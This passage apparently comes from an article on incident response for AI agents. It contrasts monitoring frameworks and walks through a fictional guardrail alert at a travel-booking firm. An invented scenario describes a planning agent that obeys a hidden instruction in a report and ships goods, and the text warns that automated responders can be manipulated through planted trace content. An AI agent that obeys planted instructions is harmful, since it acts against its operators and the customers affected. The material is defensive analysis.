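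The AI Safety Institute argues that NIST's framework was not designed for systems whose behaviour changes during operation. In one of its scenarios, a production-planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer insists the model is normal, the supplier blames an unexpected command, and nobody finds the cause. In the better version, another AI system reads the agent's logs and blocks only that shipment. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates this approach but doesn't show that it works.

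Automatic containment is useful because an agent can do a lot of damage before a person reads the alert. But an automated responder that reads traces also reads whatever an attacker has planted in them, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI tools for investigating incidents can become targets. Such a tool can also be wrong without being manipulated, as Claude Code was when it gave a "not malware" verdict in the LiteLLM case. Wrenfield could let software take steps that expire automatically, such as the restriction on the booking tool, and leave suspensions to a person.

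### One afternoon, two possible causes

At 13:54, Wrenfield releases a new version of the guardrail that looks for attempts to open other customers' bookings. From 14:00, it triggers at three times the usual rate. Four accounts may be probing for strangers' itineraries, with the timing of the release a coincidence, or the new version may be mistaking ordinary requests about a colleague's trip for intrusions.

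The first 18 minutes are the same in both:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:10 | An alert fires, with 50 triggers in ten minutes. The usual number is 17 and the limit is 41. |
| 14:11 | The person on call copies the traces, pauses deletion and freezes releases. |
| 14:12 | She estimates the probability of an attack at 12.5%. |
| 14:13 | She restricts the booking tool to trips booked by the same account, until 14:43. |
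| 14:18 | A search of the traces shows which accounts the triggers came from. |

Her estimate starts from even odds because about half of the past spikes in this rule were attacks. A release in the previous hour is seven times as common before a fault as before an attack, which lowers the odds of an attack to 1 to 7, or 12.5%. That is still above 9%, so she takes the steps that are easy to undo and doesn't suspend anyone.

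By 14:18 there have been 60 extra triggers, and the attack and fault versions of the example begin to differ. In past incidents, a handful of accounts caused most of the extra triggers in 50% of attacks and 1% of faults. The triggers were spread widely across accounts in 10% of attacks and 90% of faults.

| Time | Attack | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 14:18 | All 60 come from four accounts. The probability of an attack rises to 88%. | The 60 come from 56 accounts. The probability falls to 1.6%. |
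| 14:19 | She suspends the four accounts, ends their sessions and revokes their keys. Their owners see only "temporarily unavailable" and a support address. | She lifts the restriction on the booking tool, which has disrupted about 20 sessions. |
| 14:22 | She replays the blocked requests. The old guardrail blocks nearly all of them too, so the new one stays. | She replays the blocked requests. The old guardrail lets two thirds of them through. |
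| 14:25 | She finds two quiet accounts with the same payment card and throttles them. | She rolls the guardrail back. |
| 14:27 | She asks support not to discuss the guardrail with callers. | She posts a notice that a filter has wrongly refused some requests since 14:00. |
| 14:36 | An engineer lists every booking that the tool returned to the six accounts. | The ten-minute count is back to 18. |
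| 14:40 | The list includes one stranger's itinerary, which an account opened at 14:07 without setting off the guardrail. | Support writes to the 56 customers. |
| 14:43 | She renews the restriction and calls the company's lawyer about reporting the breach. | An engineer saves the wrongly blocked requests as tests for the next version. |
| 15:40 | An engineer finishes a permanent rule that opens a colleague's trip only if both accounts belong to the same employer. | She ends the release freeze. |
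| 16:00 | After a replay of honest sessions shows no wrong refusals, she replaces the emergency restriction with the new rule. | |

Nearly every later step depends on the search at 14:18. If she had skipped it in the attack and treated the release as the cause, the rollback would have left the four accounts active, and their owner would have learned from the public notice which filter was blocking the attack. In the fault, suspending every account with an extra trigger would have locked out 56 customers, most of whom had only tried to change a colleague's trip.
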